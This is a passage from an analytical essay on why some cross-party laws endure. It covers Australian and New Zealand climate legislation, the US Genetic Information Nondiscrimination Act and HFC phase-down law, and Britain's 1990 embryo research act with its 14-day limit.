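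The Authority therefore survived because it was established by statute, so ministers could not close it without the Senate, and they lacked the votes there. Australia also had a Climate Commission, which explained climate science to the public. Because it was not established by statute, Abbott's government was able to close it within days of taking office. Its members continued their work as the Climate Council, funded by private donations.

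### A new target without the opposition

Labor regained power in May 2022 and passed the Climate Change Act that September. The Act sets targets of cutting emissions to 43 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030 and to net zero by 2050. The minister must report to parliament every year, and the Climate Change Authority advises on that report and on future targets. The Coalition, apart from the Liberal MP Bridget Archer, voted against the Act, even though the previous Liberal prime minister, Scott Morrison, had adopted the same net zero target a year earlier.

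For a few years the parties agreed on the goal of net zero but not on a law. That agreement ended in November 2025, when the National Party, the Liberals' rural partner, voted to drop net zero. The Liberals, who had just suffered a heavy election defeat, followed within days. Their leader, Sussan Ley, said net zero would be "welcome" but that energy affordability would come first, according to Japan Today's *Australia's opposition ditches commitment to net zero emissions*. Britain's Conservatives had made a similar change in policy the month before.

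The Act is still in force, and its reporting duties make Australia's shortfall easy to see. In November 2026 the government told parliament that emissions had fallen by 6.2 million tonnes in a year. Head Topics' *Australia's emissions fall 6.2 million tonnes* reported the Authority's assessment that the country needed to cut four to five times as much, 25 to 30 million tonnes a year, to reach its 2030 and 2035 targets. On existing policies, emissions in 2035 would be 48 per cent below their 2005 level, while Labor has promised a cut of 62 to 70 per cent.

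### Why one law was amended and the other repealed

National had voted for New Zealand's law and the Australian Coalition had voted against Australia's, but those votes explain the outcomes only loosely. In office, National kept net zero for most gases, the five-year budgets and the Commission. Then, as Bridges had warned, it rewrote the methane range, which it had opposed all along. National's 2019 vote seems to have held it mainly to the parts of the law it already agreed with.

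Labour created New Zealand's emissions trading scheme in September 2008 over National's opposition. National took office two months later and roughly halved what companies had to pay, but kept the scheme. So a carbon price passed by one side could survive a change of government, much as the near-unanimous Act did. National had its own reasons to want some form of emissions trading, whereas Abbott had won his party's leadership by opposing it. The incoming party's aims seem to have mattered more to whether these laws survived than how it had voted on them.

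Visible costs to households explain part of the difference. New Zealand's 2019 Act imposed no direct charges. Australia's carbon price raised electricity bills that were already climbing, mainly because of spending on the grid. The Australian Treasury estimated that it would cost the average household A$9.90 a week and that compensation would average A$10.10, so the typical family should have come out slightly ahead. But the cost appeared by name on power bills, while the compensation came through tax cuts and benefit increases that few people connected with the carbon price. Gillard's broken promise made matters worse by turning a dispute about prices into one about honesty. New Zealand's trading scheme also raised fuel and power prices, but without a hated name or a broken promise.

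The importance of farming and mining to a country is a better guide to which parts of a climate law will weaken than to whether the law will survive. New Zealand's farmers have escaped a carbon price under governments of both sides, and in July 2026 even Labour's leader was reluctant to bring them back into the trading scheme, according to the Otago Daily Times' *New Zealand 'on track for net zero': Luxon*. Australia is the world's second-largest coal exporter, but Turnbull had already won generous terms for the mines when his party rejected the deal. Exports may also have helped the New Zealand Act. Luxon said that if the country left the Paris Agreement, its products would be "kicked off the shelves" overseas. Foreign supermarkets can stop buying New Zealand butter for environmental reasons much more easily than a steelworks can stop buying Australian coal.

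Small majorities explain less about why climate laws were later weakened or repealed than one might expect. The Australian carbon price passed the House by two votes, but a margin of twenty would not have saved it from a government elected to abolish it. How well the laws held up depended on how many votes their opponents later needed and whose votes those were. Abbott had to get his bills through a Senate he did not control, and lost some of them there. New Zealand has a single chamber, so a government with a majority can take less than a week to amend a law that 119 MPs had supported.

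### Advisers whose advice is unwanted

After 2014 Australian ministers could not close the Climate Change Authority, but they could still ignore its advice. It had recommended cutting emissions by at least 15 per cent by 2020, and the government kept its target of 5 per cent. The Authority's first chair, the former central bank governor Bernie Fraser, resigned in 2015. Ministers filled the empty seats and ran the Authority with a small staff. It had little influence for most of a decade. Its survival became useful only in 2022, when a government that wanted advice could use an existing body with the legal powers to give it, rather than create a new one.

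New Zealand's Commission has remained more useful to the public than to ministers. In July 2026 it reported that the government had ignored its advice the year before and that existing policies might miss the targets. Luxon disagreed and said the country was on track, but the report gave journalists and opposition parties an official finding to cite against him. The Commission also won a small, technical argument the following month. After hearing from it and others, ministers dropped a plan to set the trading scheme's limits every two years instead of every year. The government seems to have been willing to take the Commission's advice on running a carbon market, but not on how much farmers should cut.

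Political parties now disagree over both bodies. In New Zealand, Opportunity wants protection for the Commission as a condition of its support for Luxon. In Australia, the Coalition's October 2026 list of spending cuts included abolishing a "net-zero advisory body", according to UA.News' *Australia opposition unveils $31bn in spending cuts*, which cited ABC News. This could mean the Climate Change Authority or the newer Net Zero Economy Authority, which helps workers and regions that depend on fossil fuels. The Climate Change Authority's chair, Matt Kean, is a former Liberal treasurer of New South Wales, but the Liberal Party has not returned to the target.

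## Two United States laws: genetic discrimination and refrigerant gases

Two American laws put duties directly on companies, whereas the climate laws of Britain, Sweden, Denmark and New Zealand put their main duties on governments, which decide later who has to pay. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) bars health insurers and employers from discriminating against people because of their genes. The American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020 (AIM Act) cuts the supply of a family of gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Members of both parties sponsored each law, no disaster prompted either, and both are still in force.

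### What GINA forbids

GINA defines genetic information as the results of genetic tests taken by a person or their relatives, and the family's history of disease. Health insurers may not use it to refuse cover or set premiums, and may not require anyone to take a genetic test. Employers with 15 or more workers may not use it when they hire, fire or promote people and, with a few exceptions, may not ask for it.

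The protection ends at diagnosis. After the insurance rules took effect in 2009, an insurer could no longer charge a woman more because she carried a mutation that made breast cancer likely, but it could still charge her more once she developed it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 closed most of that gap by stopping health insurers from turning away people who were already ill.

GINA does not apply to life, disability or long-term care insurance. Louise Slaughter, the New York Democrat who was the law's main sponsor in the House of Representatives, explains why in her history of the bill, *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (2013). She writes that these policies make large payouts, so people who knew they were at high risk could buy more cover shortly before they needed it.

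An invented example shows how serious this could be. Suppose one customer in 100 carries a gene that gives a 50 per cent chance of a claim, and everyone else has a 1 per cent chance. If each buys $100,000 of cover and the insurer cannot ask about genes, it must charge everyone $1,490 to break even. If the carriers know their test results and buy ten times as much, the break-even price for $100,000 of cover rises to about $5,500. The other customers, whose risk justifies a price of only $1,000, would start to leave, and the price would rise again. Health insurance is less vulnerable because it mostly pays for treatment as people need it, and nobody can usefully buy ten times as much.

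Another reason for GINA's narrow scope was that a wider law would not have won enough support in Congress, according to Areheart and Roberts (2019), two law professors who studied the act's first decade.

### A law ahead of the problem

Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, calls GINA the first preemptive antidiscrimination law in American history, meaning that Congress acted before the discrimination was common. Earlier civil rights laws responded to long-standing and obvious mistreatment, but GINA's supporters and opponents agreed that there was little evidence of genetic discrimination.

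There were a few cases of employers misusing genetic tests. In 2000 a worker at the Burlington Northern Santa Fe railway discovered that the company had secretly tested employees for a genetic tendency to carpal tunnel syndrome, a wrist condition. A federal laboratory in California had tested staff for sickle cell markers without their consent. In a 1996 survey, 13 per cent of respondents believed that they or their relatives had lost or failed to get a job because of a genetic condition, but the survey did not measure how often this had actually happened. The railway case also helped opponents of a new law, because federal officials had settled it under the existing disability law.

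Scientists were more worried that the fear of discrimination would stop people from taking tests or joining studies, in case an insurer saw the results. Even among specialists in cancer genetics, 26 per cent said in one survey that they would take a genetic test under a false name. Francis Collins, who led the government's project to sequence the human genome, co-wrote the 1995 article that first interested Slaughter in the subject. Only about 300 genetic tests existed then, mostly for rare diseases, but researchers expected many more, and the number had passed 1,200 by 2008.

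Companies that developed tests and drugs had the same worry because they needed customers. The fear was already keeping people away from useful tests, whether or not any insurer would have misused the results. Congress therefore had a reason to act early, even without proof that discrimination was widespread.

### Thirteen years in Congress

Slaughter introduced her first bill in December 1995. By mid-1998, more than 200 of the House's 435 members had sponsored a revised version. She tried to force a vote with a discharge petition, which takes a bill out of committee if 218 members sign, but she fell short because Republicans who signed would have been openly defying their leaders.

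The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, led a coalition of employers against the bill, arguing that state and federal laws already gave enough protection and that employers would face frivolous lawsuits. The coalition's opposition mattered more from 1999, when Slaughter extended the bill from health insurance to employment.

Presidents from both parties wanted a law. Bill Clinton banned genetic discrimination in the federal civil service in 2000, and George W. Bush endorsed legislation in June 2001. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress turned to security. The Senate passed a bill by 95 to 0 in 2003 and another by 98 to 0 in 2005, according to the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*. In the House, 242 members sponsored the first bill and 244 the second, a clear majority each time, but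 neither got a vote there. Slaughter blames the Republican committee chairmen, among them John Boehner and Joe Barton, and the employers who lobbied them. Handing the bill to a Republican colleague, Judy Biggert, in 2005 made no difference.

Slaughter's account is partisan and wrong on one point. She credits the two Senate votes to a promise by Democratic leaders, but Republicans controlled the Senate both times. Her other explanation is more convincing: senators could safely vote yes because they knew the House would kill the bill. The opposition seems to have come from a few people who controlled the House's agenda rather than from the Republican Party as a whole.

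Democrats won the House in the 2006 elections, and in April 2007 the House passed the bill 420 to 3. One senator, the Oklahoma Republican Tom Coburn, then held it up for most of a year. He feared, among other things, that people could sue an employer twice over the same decision, once as an employer and once as the provider of a health plan. A Democratic aide suggested a "firewall" clause that prevents this, and Coburn stopped blocking the bill. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 in April 2008, the House agreed 414 to 1 in May, and Bush signed it.

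In the pension reforms that Alan Jacobs studied, the power to block led to a bargain because both sides feared what would happen if they did nothing. The committee chairmen who blocked GINA had no such fear. Employers were content with existing law, so the chairmen, who were their allies, could refuse to hold a vote even though most of the House supported the bill.

### GINA's record

The long negotiations had already narrowed the law. GINA forbids only deliberate discrimination, so it does not cover a rule that happens to exclude people with certain genes, such as a height requirement that also screens out people prone to heart disease. Congress promised that a commission would reconsider this after six years, but in 2019 Areheart and Roberts reported that the commission had still not met.

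Later attempts to narrow GINA concerned workplace wellness programmes, in which employers reward staff for sharing information about their health. The Act allows these programmes to collect genetic information only if they are voluntary. In 2016 the federal employment regulator decided that a programme could offer an incentive worth up to 30 per cent of the cost of health cover and still count as voluntary, though employers still could not pay for a spouse's or child's genetic information. A court struck the rule down because the regulator had not explained its choice. In 2017 a House committee approved a bill that would have let employers put more pressure on workers to share genetic information. All 22 Republicans on the committee voted for it and all 17 Democrats voted against it, but it never became law.

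Areheart and Roberts read every federal decision they could find on a GINA claim between November 2009 and June 2018. Of the 184 decisions, 77 involved a plausible claim, and these came from 48 cases. No plaintiff in those cases alleged discrimination because of a genetic test result, which Congress had mainly set out to prevent. In January 2020 Bloomberg Law's *Genetic Bias Law Has Worked Perfectly, or Maybe Not at All* reported that nobody had yet won a case about an employer's use of genetic information.

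Workers have done better in cases where an employer merely asked for their DNA. In 2015 a jury awarded $2.2 million to two warehouse workers in Georgia whose employer had tested their DNA to find out who was leaving faeces on the premises. Areheart and Roberts conclude that GINA has become a useful employee privacy law, which hardly anyone had intended.

The lack of cases could mean that GINA deterred discrimination or that there was never much to deter. Roberts predicted in 2010 that nobody would be able to tell which. The court record also provides no evidence about health insurers, because the Act gives patients no explicit right to sue them. Better evidence suggests that the Act did little to achieve its aim of reassuring the public. A 2011 survey found that only 16 per cent of Americans knew the law existed, and it could not have reassured those who had never heard of it.

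### The ozone hole and the Montreal Protocol

The AIM Act had a precedent that GINA lacked. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1987 two dozen countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and the American Senate approved it unanimously the next year. Congress required a complete phase-out in the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990, which passed by 401 to 25 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate. Those amendments dealt mostly with smog and acid rain, so the totals are weak evidence of support for the ozone provisions alone.

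British scientists reported the ozone hole, a severe seasonal thinning of the layer over Antarctica, in May 1985. It was sudden and frightening, but it was not a triggering crisis as defined here, because it caused no large, visible harm to people. The timing also suggests that it was not the only cause of these successes, although it often gets the credit. Governments had signed a first framework treaty two months before the announcement, and when they signed the Protocol, scientists had not yet settled what caused the hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, maintained in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that because the cause was still unsettled, the hole did not drive the talks.

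He may have underestimated the ozone hole's effect on the mood outside the conference room. His argument was much weaker by 1990, because aircraft measurements had tied the hole to chlorine from CFCs. The hole is best described as a warning that came halfway through the process, and it probably did more to turn a 50 per cent cut into a ban than to produce the original agreement.

Industry also mattered. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had fought regulation for years. In 1986 American producers accepted the idea of international limits, partly because they feared that Congress would otherwise restrict them but not their foreign rivals. DuPont also expected to sell the replacements.

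### Why manufacturers wanted another law

Those replacements included hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs. They contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer, but a tonne of a typical HFC traps hundreds or thousands of times as much heat as a tonne of carbon dioxide. By the 2010s two American companies, Honeywell and DuPont's offshoot Chemours, had invested heavily in newer gases that warm the climate far less.

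Manufacturers of HFC substitutes needed a law to create a market for them. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to restrict HFCs using the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Two years later, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress had written those provisions for substances that deplete ozone, and that the agency could not use them to make companies replace HFCs. Honeywell and Chemours had sided with the agency in the case. California and other states then began to write their own limits, so manufacturers faced a growing variety of state rules and no national one.

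The AIM Act's lead sponsors in the Senate were John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, where Honeywell makes its new refrigerants, and Tom Carper, a Democrat from Delaware, where Chemours has its headquarters. They gathered 34 cosponsors, half from each party, with support from environmental groups and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, according to NRDC's *Bipartisan HFC Bill Gets Socially-Distanced Senate Hearing*. The Chamber had led the campaign against GINA, but it published a coalition letter in favor of the AIM Act, predicting that the law would create factory jobs and increase America's share of the world market for cooling and heating equipment by 25 per cent (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2020).

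### How the cap works

The Act limits the total warming effect of the HFCs that companies produce or import, so they can meet it by using less gas or by switching to milder ones. If *m* is the number of tonnes of each gas and *g* is its warming effect compared with carbon dioxide, then

*m*₁*g*₁ + *m*₂*g*₂ + … ≤ *sB*,

where *B* is a baseline that reflects past use and *s* is the share that the law allows in a given year. A tonne of the refrigerant in most older car air conditioners counts as 1,430 tonnes. The EPA divides the total into allowances, and companies may trade them.

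| Years | Share of baseline allowed |
|---|---|
| To 2023 | 90% |
| 2024–2028 | 60% |
| 2029–2033 | 30% |
| 2034–2035 | 20% |
| From 2036 | 15% |

Unlike the British carbon budgets, this schedule leaves little to the government's discretion. A company without allowances cannot legally import the gas, whatever the current administration thinks of the target. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Phasing Down HFCs* reports that the EPA expects the cuts to prevent emissions equivalent to 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, or nearly three years of emissions from American power stations.

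A separate part of the Act lets the agency restrict HFCs in particular products. These rules make sure buyers move to new gases as supply shrinks, but they depend on the agency and are much easier to change.

### The bargain over state laws

Early in 2020 Kennedy threatened to hold up a bipartisan energy bill unless the Senate added the AIM Act to it, according to The Hill's *Senators reach compromise on greenhouse gas amendment stalling bipartisan energy bill*. John Barrasso, the Wyoming Republican who chaired the environment committee, was the main obstacle. He and other Republicans wanted federal law to override state rules on HFCs, partly for consistency and partly to protect users who had no substitute.

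The three senators reached an agreement in September. Scientific American's *Congress Passes Major Climate Legislation in Year-End Omnibus* describes the result as a narrow clause that blocks new state rules for at least five years on certain uses that lack a ready substitute, such as medical inhalers. States kept their power over all other uses. According to a summary by AHRI (2020), the equipment manufacturers' association, the remaining changes were generally minor and mostly addressed concerns from smaller users of HFCs.

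Barrasso had asked for uniform national rules and accepted protection for the users who would have suffered most without them. He could do this because the two parts of his demand were separable. Manufacturers accepted the compromise too, presumably because a national cap on supply gave them most of what they wanted, and because states have less reason to write their own rules when a federal one is working. GINA similarly sets a national minimum and lets states go further, as California did in 2011 when it extended protection to housing and mortgage lending. Congress has found it harder to settle how federal law should treat state law on AI.

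The energy bill stalled, so in December five senators announced that the AIM Act would go into the year-end spending bill, along with measures on carbon capture and diesel engines (Office of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's *Senators Announce Historic Bipartisan Agreement on Environmental Innovation Legislation*). The Senate passed the package, which also contained pandemic relief, by 92 to 6, and President Trump signed it on 27 December 2020.

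The 92 votes are weak evidence of support for the AIM Act, because almost no member of Congress could vote against a package of that size over a clause on refrigerants. A House subcommittee had voted on a companion bill by itself that March and approved it by only 13 to 9, according to LegiScan's *US HB5544* (2020).

The Senate came closer to a separate vote in September 2022, when it ratified the Kigali Amendment, a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol that commits countries to cutting HFCs. Ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and the result was 69 to 27. Support was bipartisan, but Republicans voted 27 to 21 against, even though American law already required the cuts and countries outside the agreement will face trade restrictions from 2033.

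### The rules loosen but the cap stays

In May 2026 the EPA, again under President Trump, relaxed some rules on products. New supermarket refrigeration systems were to use gases with no more than 150 or 300 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, depending on the system's size. The agency postponed those limits to 2032 and set a temporary limit of 1,400 times, according to National Law Review's *EPA Finalizes Targeted Relief from HFC Technology Transitions Rule* (2026). Cold storage warehouses and chip makers also got more time. The agency expected the changes to save $976 million, mostly for supermarkets. The EPA had already agreed to reconsider the rules in June 2024, under President Biden, according to Mondaq's *EPA Finalizes Changes To "Technology Transitions" Provisions Of The AIM Act* (2026), so this was not wholly a change of party policy.

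The new rule did not change the cap, so the total national allowance keeps shrinking. A tonne of refrigerant at the temporary limit uses more than nine times as much of that allowance as a tonne at the limit of 150. Supermarkets that delay will therefore compete with other buyers for a scarcer gas. According to HARDI (2026), an association of equipment distributors, the agency predicted that refrigerant prices would rise by 12 to 24 per cent by 2029 as a result.

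HARDI and two contractors' associations sued in June. *EPA’s HFC delay tests Trump’s made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026) reported a backlash from American manufacturers. Several states and NRDC filed their own suits in July (Gray, 2026, *EPA Faces New Lawsuits Over HFC Refrigerant Rule Rollback*). The Supreme Court had meanwhile declined to hear a separate case that sought to curb the agency's power under the Act.

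This is the kind of policy feedback that British climate law mostly failed to create. Companies had prepared for the new gases for over a decade, and some went to court against a deregulating government to keep the deadlines. The same three associations welcomed the part of the rule that let their members install leftover air conditioners that use an older gas, so they were not defending regulation in general.

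The cap will be harder to maintain from 2029, when the allowance halves. Supermarkets that install old-style systems before then will need refrigerant to top them up for years, which gives them a reason to ask Congress for a larger allowance.

### Do only cheap laws pass?

Both laws dealt with a narrow subject and imposed modest costs on few companies. An organised industry stood to gain from each. Makers of genetic tests wanted customers willing to be tested, and makers of new refrigerants wanted a national market. The preference for one federal rule over state laws was much stronger for refrigerants. The employers who fought GINA said they could accept the existing state laws.

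A sceptic would say this shows only that Congress passes cheap laws, and there is a lot of truth in that. Negotiators took the most expensive parts out of GINA, and the EPA relaxed its refrigerant rules when supermarkets objected to the cost. GINA was slow to pass even though it was cheap, which is a bad sign for early action on something costly.

But the genetic discrimination law imposed little burden partly because it came early. Few employers used genetic tests in 2008, so few had to give anything up. If employers had been screening job applicants for twenty years, a ban would have threatened an established practice and the companies that sold the tests. Early regulation is easier, which is the more hopeful side of the Collingridge dilemma, but only while an industry has little at stake in the conduct a law would forbid. The refrigerant law imposed little burden for a different reason,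 which is that chemical companies had learned from three decades of ozone regulation to develop a substitute before they supported a ban.

Neither explanation helps much with a problem whose solution is expensive for powerful industries. In 2009 the House voted 219 to 212 for a bill to cap carbon dioxide emissions and phase down HFCs, but the Senate never passed it. Eleven years later Congress passed the HFC phase-down without the carbon cap, and the United States still has no national limit on carbon dioxide emissions.

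## Embryo research in Britain: a limit set in law in 1990

Britain passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990, though no disaster had prompted it. The Act lets licensed scientists study a living human embryo outside the body for up to 14 days and makes it a crime to go further. The main difficulty in passing it was that members of the same party disagreed about right and wrong. Cost was a minor issue, whereas the American laws on genes and refrigerants took long bargaining over who would bear the cost. The 14-day limit has stayed the same since 1990, while carbon budgets and refrigerant caps tighten on a schedule.

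### The Warnock Committee

In July 1978 Louise Brown became the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg in the laboratory and transfer the embryo to the womb. IVF also produced embryos that nobody would transfer, which British law had never had to deal with. In July 1982 Margaret Thatcher's government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to lead an inquiry. The resulting *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (Department of Health & Social Security, 1984) describes public pride in IVF mixed with a sense that "events were moving too fast".

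The 16 members included six doctors, three lawyers, two social workers and a professor of theology. Only one, Anne McLaren, ran a laboratory that studied embryos. Ministers had deliberately chosen people from different professions and religious traditions. This made a unanimous report unlikely, but it also made the proposals harder to dismiss as permission that scientists had given themselves.

The committee asked how people ought to treat an embryo. It declined to decide when life or personhood begins, because it thought any answer would mix facts with moral judgements. The members agreed that the human embryo should have a special status and some protection in law. Most thought the law could still allow research if scientists could not get the same results from animals or in some other way. They proposed that a new statutory body should license this research, and that any unauthorised use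 of an embryo should be a crime.

The committee set the limit at 14 days after fertilisation. According to *Should the 14-day rule for embryo research become the 28-day rule?*, an American government board had proposed the same limit in 1979, as roughly the point when an embryo finishes implanting in the womb. Warnock's committee was more interested in the primitive streak, a build-up of cells that appears on day 14 or 15. Until then an embryo can split into identical twins, so it is not yet clearly one individual.

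The Nuffield Council on Bioethics explains in *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) that the committee also considered when an embryo might begin to feel pain. The first trace of a nervous system appears at about 17 days, and according to *Why our current embryo experimentation laws are like a medical school toilet*, the committee subtracted a few days to be safe. These arguments all lead to roughly the same date, so people who disagreed about what matters in an embryo could still agree on the limit.

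Some committee members did not accept the compromise. Two social workers and a neurologist opposed all research on embryos, and other members objected to creating embryos for research. A third dissent dealt with surrogacy. Warnock published all three with the report and told ministers that the dissents reflected the range of opinion in the country.

### The bill that nearly banned the research

Parliament's first reaction was hostile. Most of the peers and MPs who spoke in the debates of October and November 1984 firmly opposed embryo research, as Theodosiou and Johnson found in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (2011). One peer called it murder "in a moral sense". In December Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced a bill to ban the creation or use of human embryos for any purpose except helping an infertile woman become pregnant.

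The Commons backed Powell's bill by 238 votes to 66 on 15 February 1985. It was a private member's bill, introduced by an individual MP rather than the government, and the vote took place on a Friday, when many MPs are in their constituencies. Fewer than half of the 650 MPs voted, so the margin probably exaggerates the opposition to research. The bill's opponents then delayed it until it ran out of time.

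In November 1984 the Medical Research Council, which funds much British research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists were already discussing regulating the field themselves until Parliament acted. The health secretary, Norman Fowler, was worried about pressure for a moratorium, and officials expected him to ask for self-regulation too. The two bodies set up the Voluntary Licensing Authority in 1985. It inspected clinics and approved research projects along the lines Warnock had proposed, but it had no legal power to stop anyone.

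Three Cambridge researchers, Peter Braude, Martin Johnson and Hester Pratt, had just begun a five-year programme that a ban would largely have ended. They started a public campaign, writing to MPs and newspapers, and by November 1985 the campaigners had formed a group called Progress, with support from several disability charities.

Their most effective argument concerned inherited disease. Doctors hoped to take a cell or two from an IVF embryo, test them for a genetic disorder and transfer only healthy embryos. In an April 1985 poll, 32 per cent supported embryo research, rising to 51 per cent when the question mentioned eliminating genetic diseases. Powell himself approved of such testing, and he lost allies who objected to discarding any embryo. By January 1988, the briefing Progress sent to every MP had 28 lines on preventing disability and five on infertility treatment.

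Some of the scientists' promises changed suspiciously fast. In an article submitted in July 1984, McLaren called embryo testing a last resort and pointed to the technical obstacles. In March 1985, a month after the vote on Powell's bill, she and a colleague wrote in *Nature* that such testing was "almost within the grasp of medical science". In 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote, a team led by Robert Winston at Hammersmith Hospital announced the first pregnancy after such a test.

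Winston said that the announcement had decisively changed opinion in Parliament. He had an obvious interest in believing this, and Johnson, who co-wrote the history, was one of the campaign's founders. IVF had also become much more familiar by then. But Theodosiou and Johnson give good evidence for their main claim, that the threat of a ban pushed scientists to develop embryo testing. The necessary methods had existed in animals for years, but hardly anyone had seriously tried to adapt them for people before 1986.

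### Two clauses and a free vote

In 1987 the government published its plan for a law, with two alternative clauses, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence on embryos up to 14 days old. Ministers introduced a bill containing both in 1989, and in April 1990 the Commons chose the one allowing research.

Offering both clauses made it easier to pass the rest of the bill, because ministers did not have to risk the whole bill on its most divisive question. The rest regulated IVF clinics and settled who a child's legal parents were. MPs were also choosing between two kinds of regulation, since either clause would have restricted what laboratories could do.

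The parties gave their MPs a free vote, as British parties have long done on abortion and capital punishment. In a free vote each MP decides how to vote, whereas normally party managers, called whips, tell MPs how to vote and can punish those who rebel. Members of both main parties voted on each side in 1990, so the Act was cross-party in a looser sense than a law that both parties' leaders support.

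A free vote takes a question out of party competition because no party has a position for its rivals to attack. A Labour candidate could not accuse the Conservatives of experimenting on embryos, or of denying treatment to sick children, when Labour MPs had also voted both ways. Agreement on climate policy ended when a new Conservative leader turned against the targets, but no party had a line on embryo research for a new leader to reverse.

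The result of a free vote is hard to predict, however. MPs had also voted freely on Powell's bill in 1985, and those who turned up supported a ban by more than three to one. The free vote meant that campaigners could change the outcome by persuading MPs, and they had five years to do so.

### What the regulator can decide

The Act created the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which began work in 1991 as the first regulator of its kind in the world. It licenses and inspects fertility clinics and research laboratories, and can refuse, suspend or remove a licence. Researchers need its approval for each project, and must show that the project serves a purpose listed in the law, such as understanding miscarriage, and that it needs human embryos. By law, the HFEA's chair must come from outside medicine and embryo research.

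The Authority has much more power than Britain's Climate Change Committee, which can only advise, but it works within limits that it cannot alter:

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether a research project may use human embryos | The Authority |
| Whether a clinic may open or stay open | The Authority |
| Whether to add a new purpose for research | Ministers, with Parliament's approval |
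| Whether to change the 14-day limit | Parliament, through a new Act |

Anyone who keeps an embryo beyond 14 days, or after the primitive streak appears if that happens sooner, can be imprisoned for up to ten years. The Authority cannot license an exception, however valuable the research.

This arrangement is one answer to the Collingridge dilemma, in which lawmakers must regulate a technology before they understand it. Parliament set the limit that mattered most to the public and left decisions that would depend on new science to a specialist body. Scientists and patients could expect the Authority to adapt, and people who were uneasy about the research could expect the limit to stay in place unless Parliament voted publicly to change it.

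### Updating the Act

Parliament has since relaxed several of the rules. The original Act allowed embryo research only if it concerned reproduction or inherited conditions. In 2001 Parliament approved regulations that extended this to serious diseases in general, mainly so that scientists could work on stem cells, which can develop into many kinds of tissue.

The 1990 definition of an embryo was less durable than the time limit. It referred to fertilisation, but scientists can make a cloned embryo without fertilising an egg. In November 2001 the High Court ruled that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. Within weeks, Parliament rushed through a ban on implanting one in a woman. Higher courts later reversed the ruling.

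A larger revision followed in 2008. The Labour government gave its MPs a free vote on the most disputed parts, including research on embryos that combine human and animal material. In *HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*, Thompson, the Authority's chief executive, later described that research as a scientific dead end. MPs had spent a lot of effort on a technique that hardly anybody now uses, although allowing it did little harm.

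The 2008 Act also allowed ministers to permit mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria are small structures that supply cells with energy, and a child inherits them from its mother. If hers are faulty, doctors can move her genetic material into a donor's egg with healthy ones. Parliament approved the necessary regulations in 2015, again on a free vote, and the Authority considers each case separately. In July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births.

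None of these changes led Parliament to reconsider whether research should be legal at all. They all kept the 14-day limit, so MPs could vote for a new use of embryos and tell worried constituents that the main safeguard was still in place.

### Is the limit arbitrary?

Both opponents and supporters of embryo research have attacked the limit since 1984. Lord Rawlinson, who opposed the research, called Warnock's report "defective" because it avoided the basic moral question. If an embryo is a person, an experiment on day 3 is as wrong as one on day 20. It is also hard to see why an experiment on day 15 should be worse than one on day 13 if an embryo is not a person. According to BioEdge, the philosopher John Harris, who supports the research, argued in 2016 that the rule rested on an outmoded value system and that scientists could learn a great deal from an extra week.

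*Are we ready for the revision of the 14-day rule?* argues that the 14-day limit is not arbitrary, because the primitive streak marks the beginning of a biological individual. This is a reason to notice day 14, but it does not show that becoming an individual is what matters morally, since an embryo that might still become twins is just as alive.

Warnock's committee never claimed that an embryo suddenly acquires moral status on day 14. It argued in the foreword to its report that people with very different beliefs all wanted "some barriers that are not to be crossed", that they would never fully agree on where to put them, and that the law had to put them somewhere. Like a speed limit or a voting age, the 14-day limit can be reasonable even if a slightly different number would have been equally reasonable.

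This reply convincingly defends having a limit, though it does little to answer the objection of anyone who regards all embryo research as killing. It also makes the number easier to change, since society can revise a limit it chose for practical reasons when those reasons change.

### Fourteen days or twenty-eight

When Parliament set the limit, scientists could not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than five or six days. In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York kept embryos alive almost to the legal limit. Researchers now have to destroy embryos that might otherwise continue to develop.

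In November 2024 the Authority decided to recommend a longer limit. Its public statement does not give a number of days, but Thompson told a conference that the Authority's members saw good arguments for 28. Under their proposal, scientists would have to apply to keep embryos for the extra fortnight, and a committee would consider each application. Applicants would have to show why they needed embryos of a particular age and keep them for as short a time as possible.

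The case for extending the limit is that scientists know little about the period between 14 and 28 days, when the first organs begin to form. From about 28 days, they can study tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or abortion. Research on days 14 to 28 might explain some miscarriages and some defects of the heart and spine.

Opponents of an extension say that scientists could not study the second week until 2016 and have barely begun to do so, and that an embryo in a dish may develop differently from one in a womb. In 2017 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics saw no strong prospect of rapid progress from a longer limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the 1980s campaign, answers that the present limit deters work even on the second week, because researchers struggle to get permission and money for projects that come close to the limit. It also cites polls from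 2017 and 2022 and a public dialogue in 2023 as evidence that the public is open to a change.

Warnock's committee chose the 14-day limit by asking when an embryo becomes an individual and when it might feel something. The 28-day limit would instead be based on the point from which scientists can get their material from other sources. People who accepted the research because of the old limit could fairly ask whether Parliament would extend the new one too, once laboratories could keep embryos alive that long.

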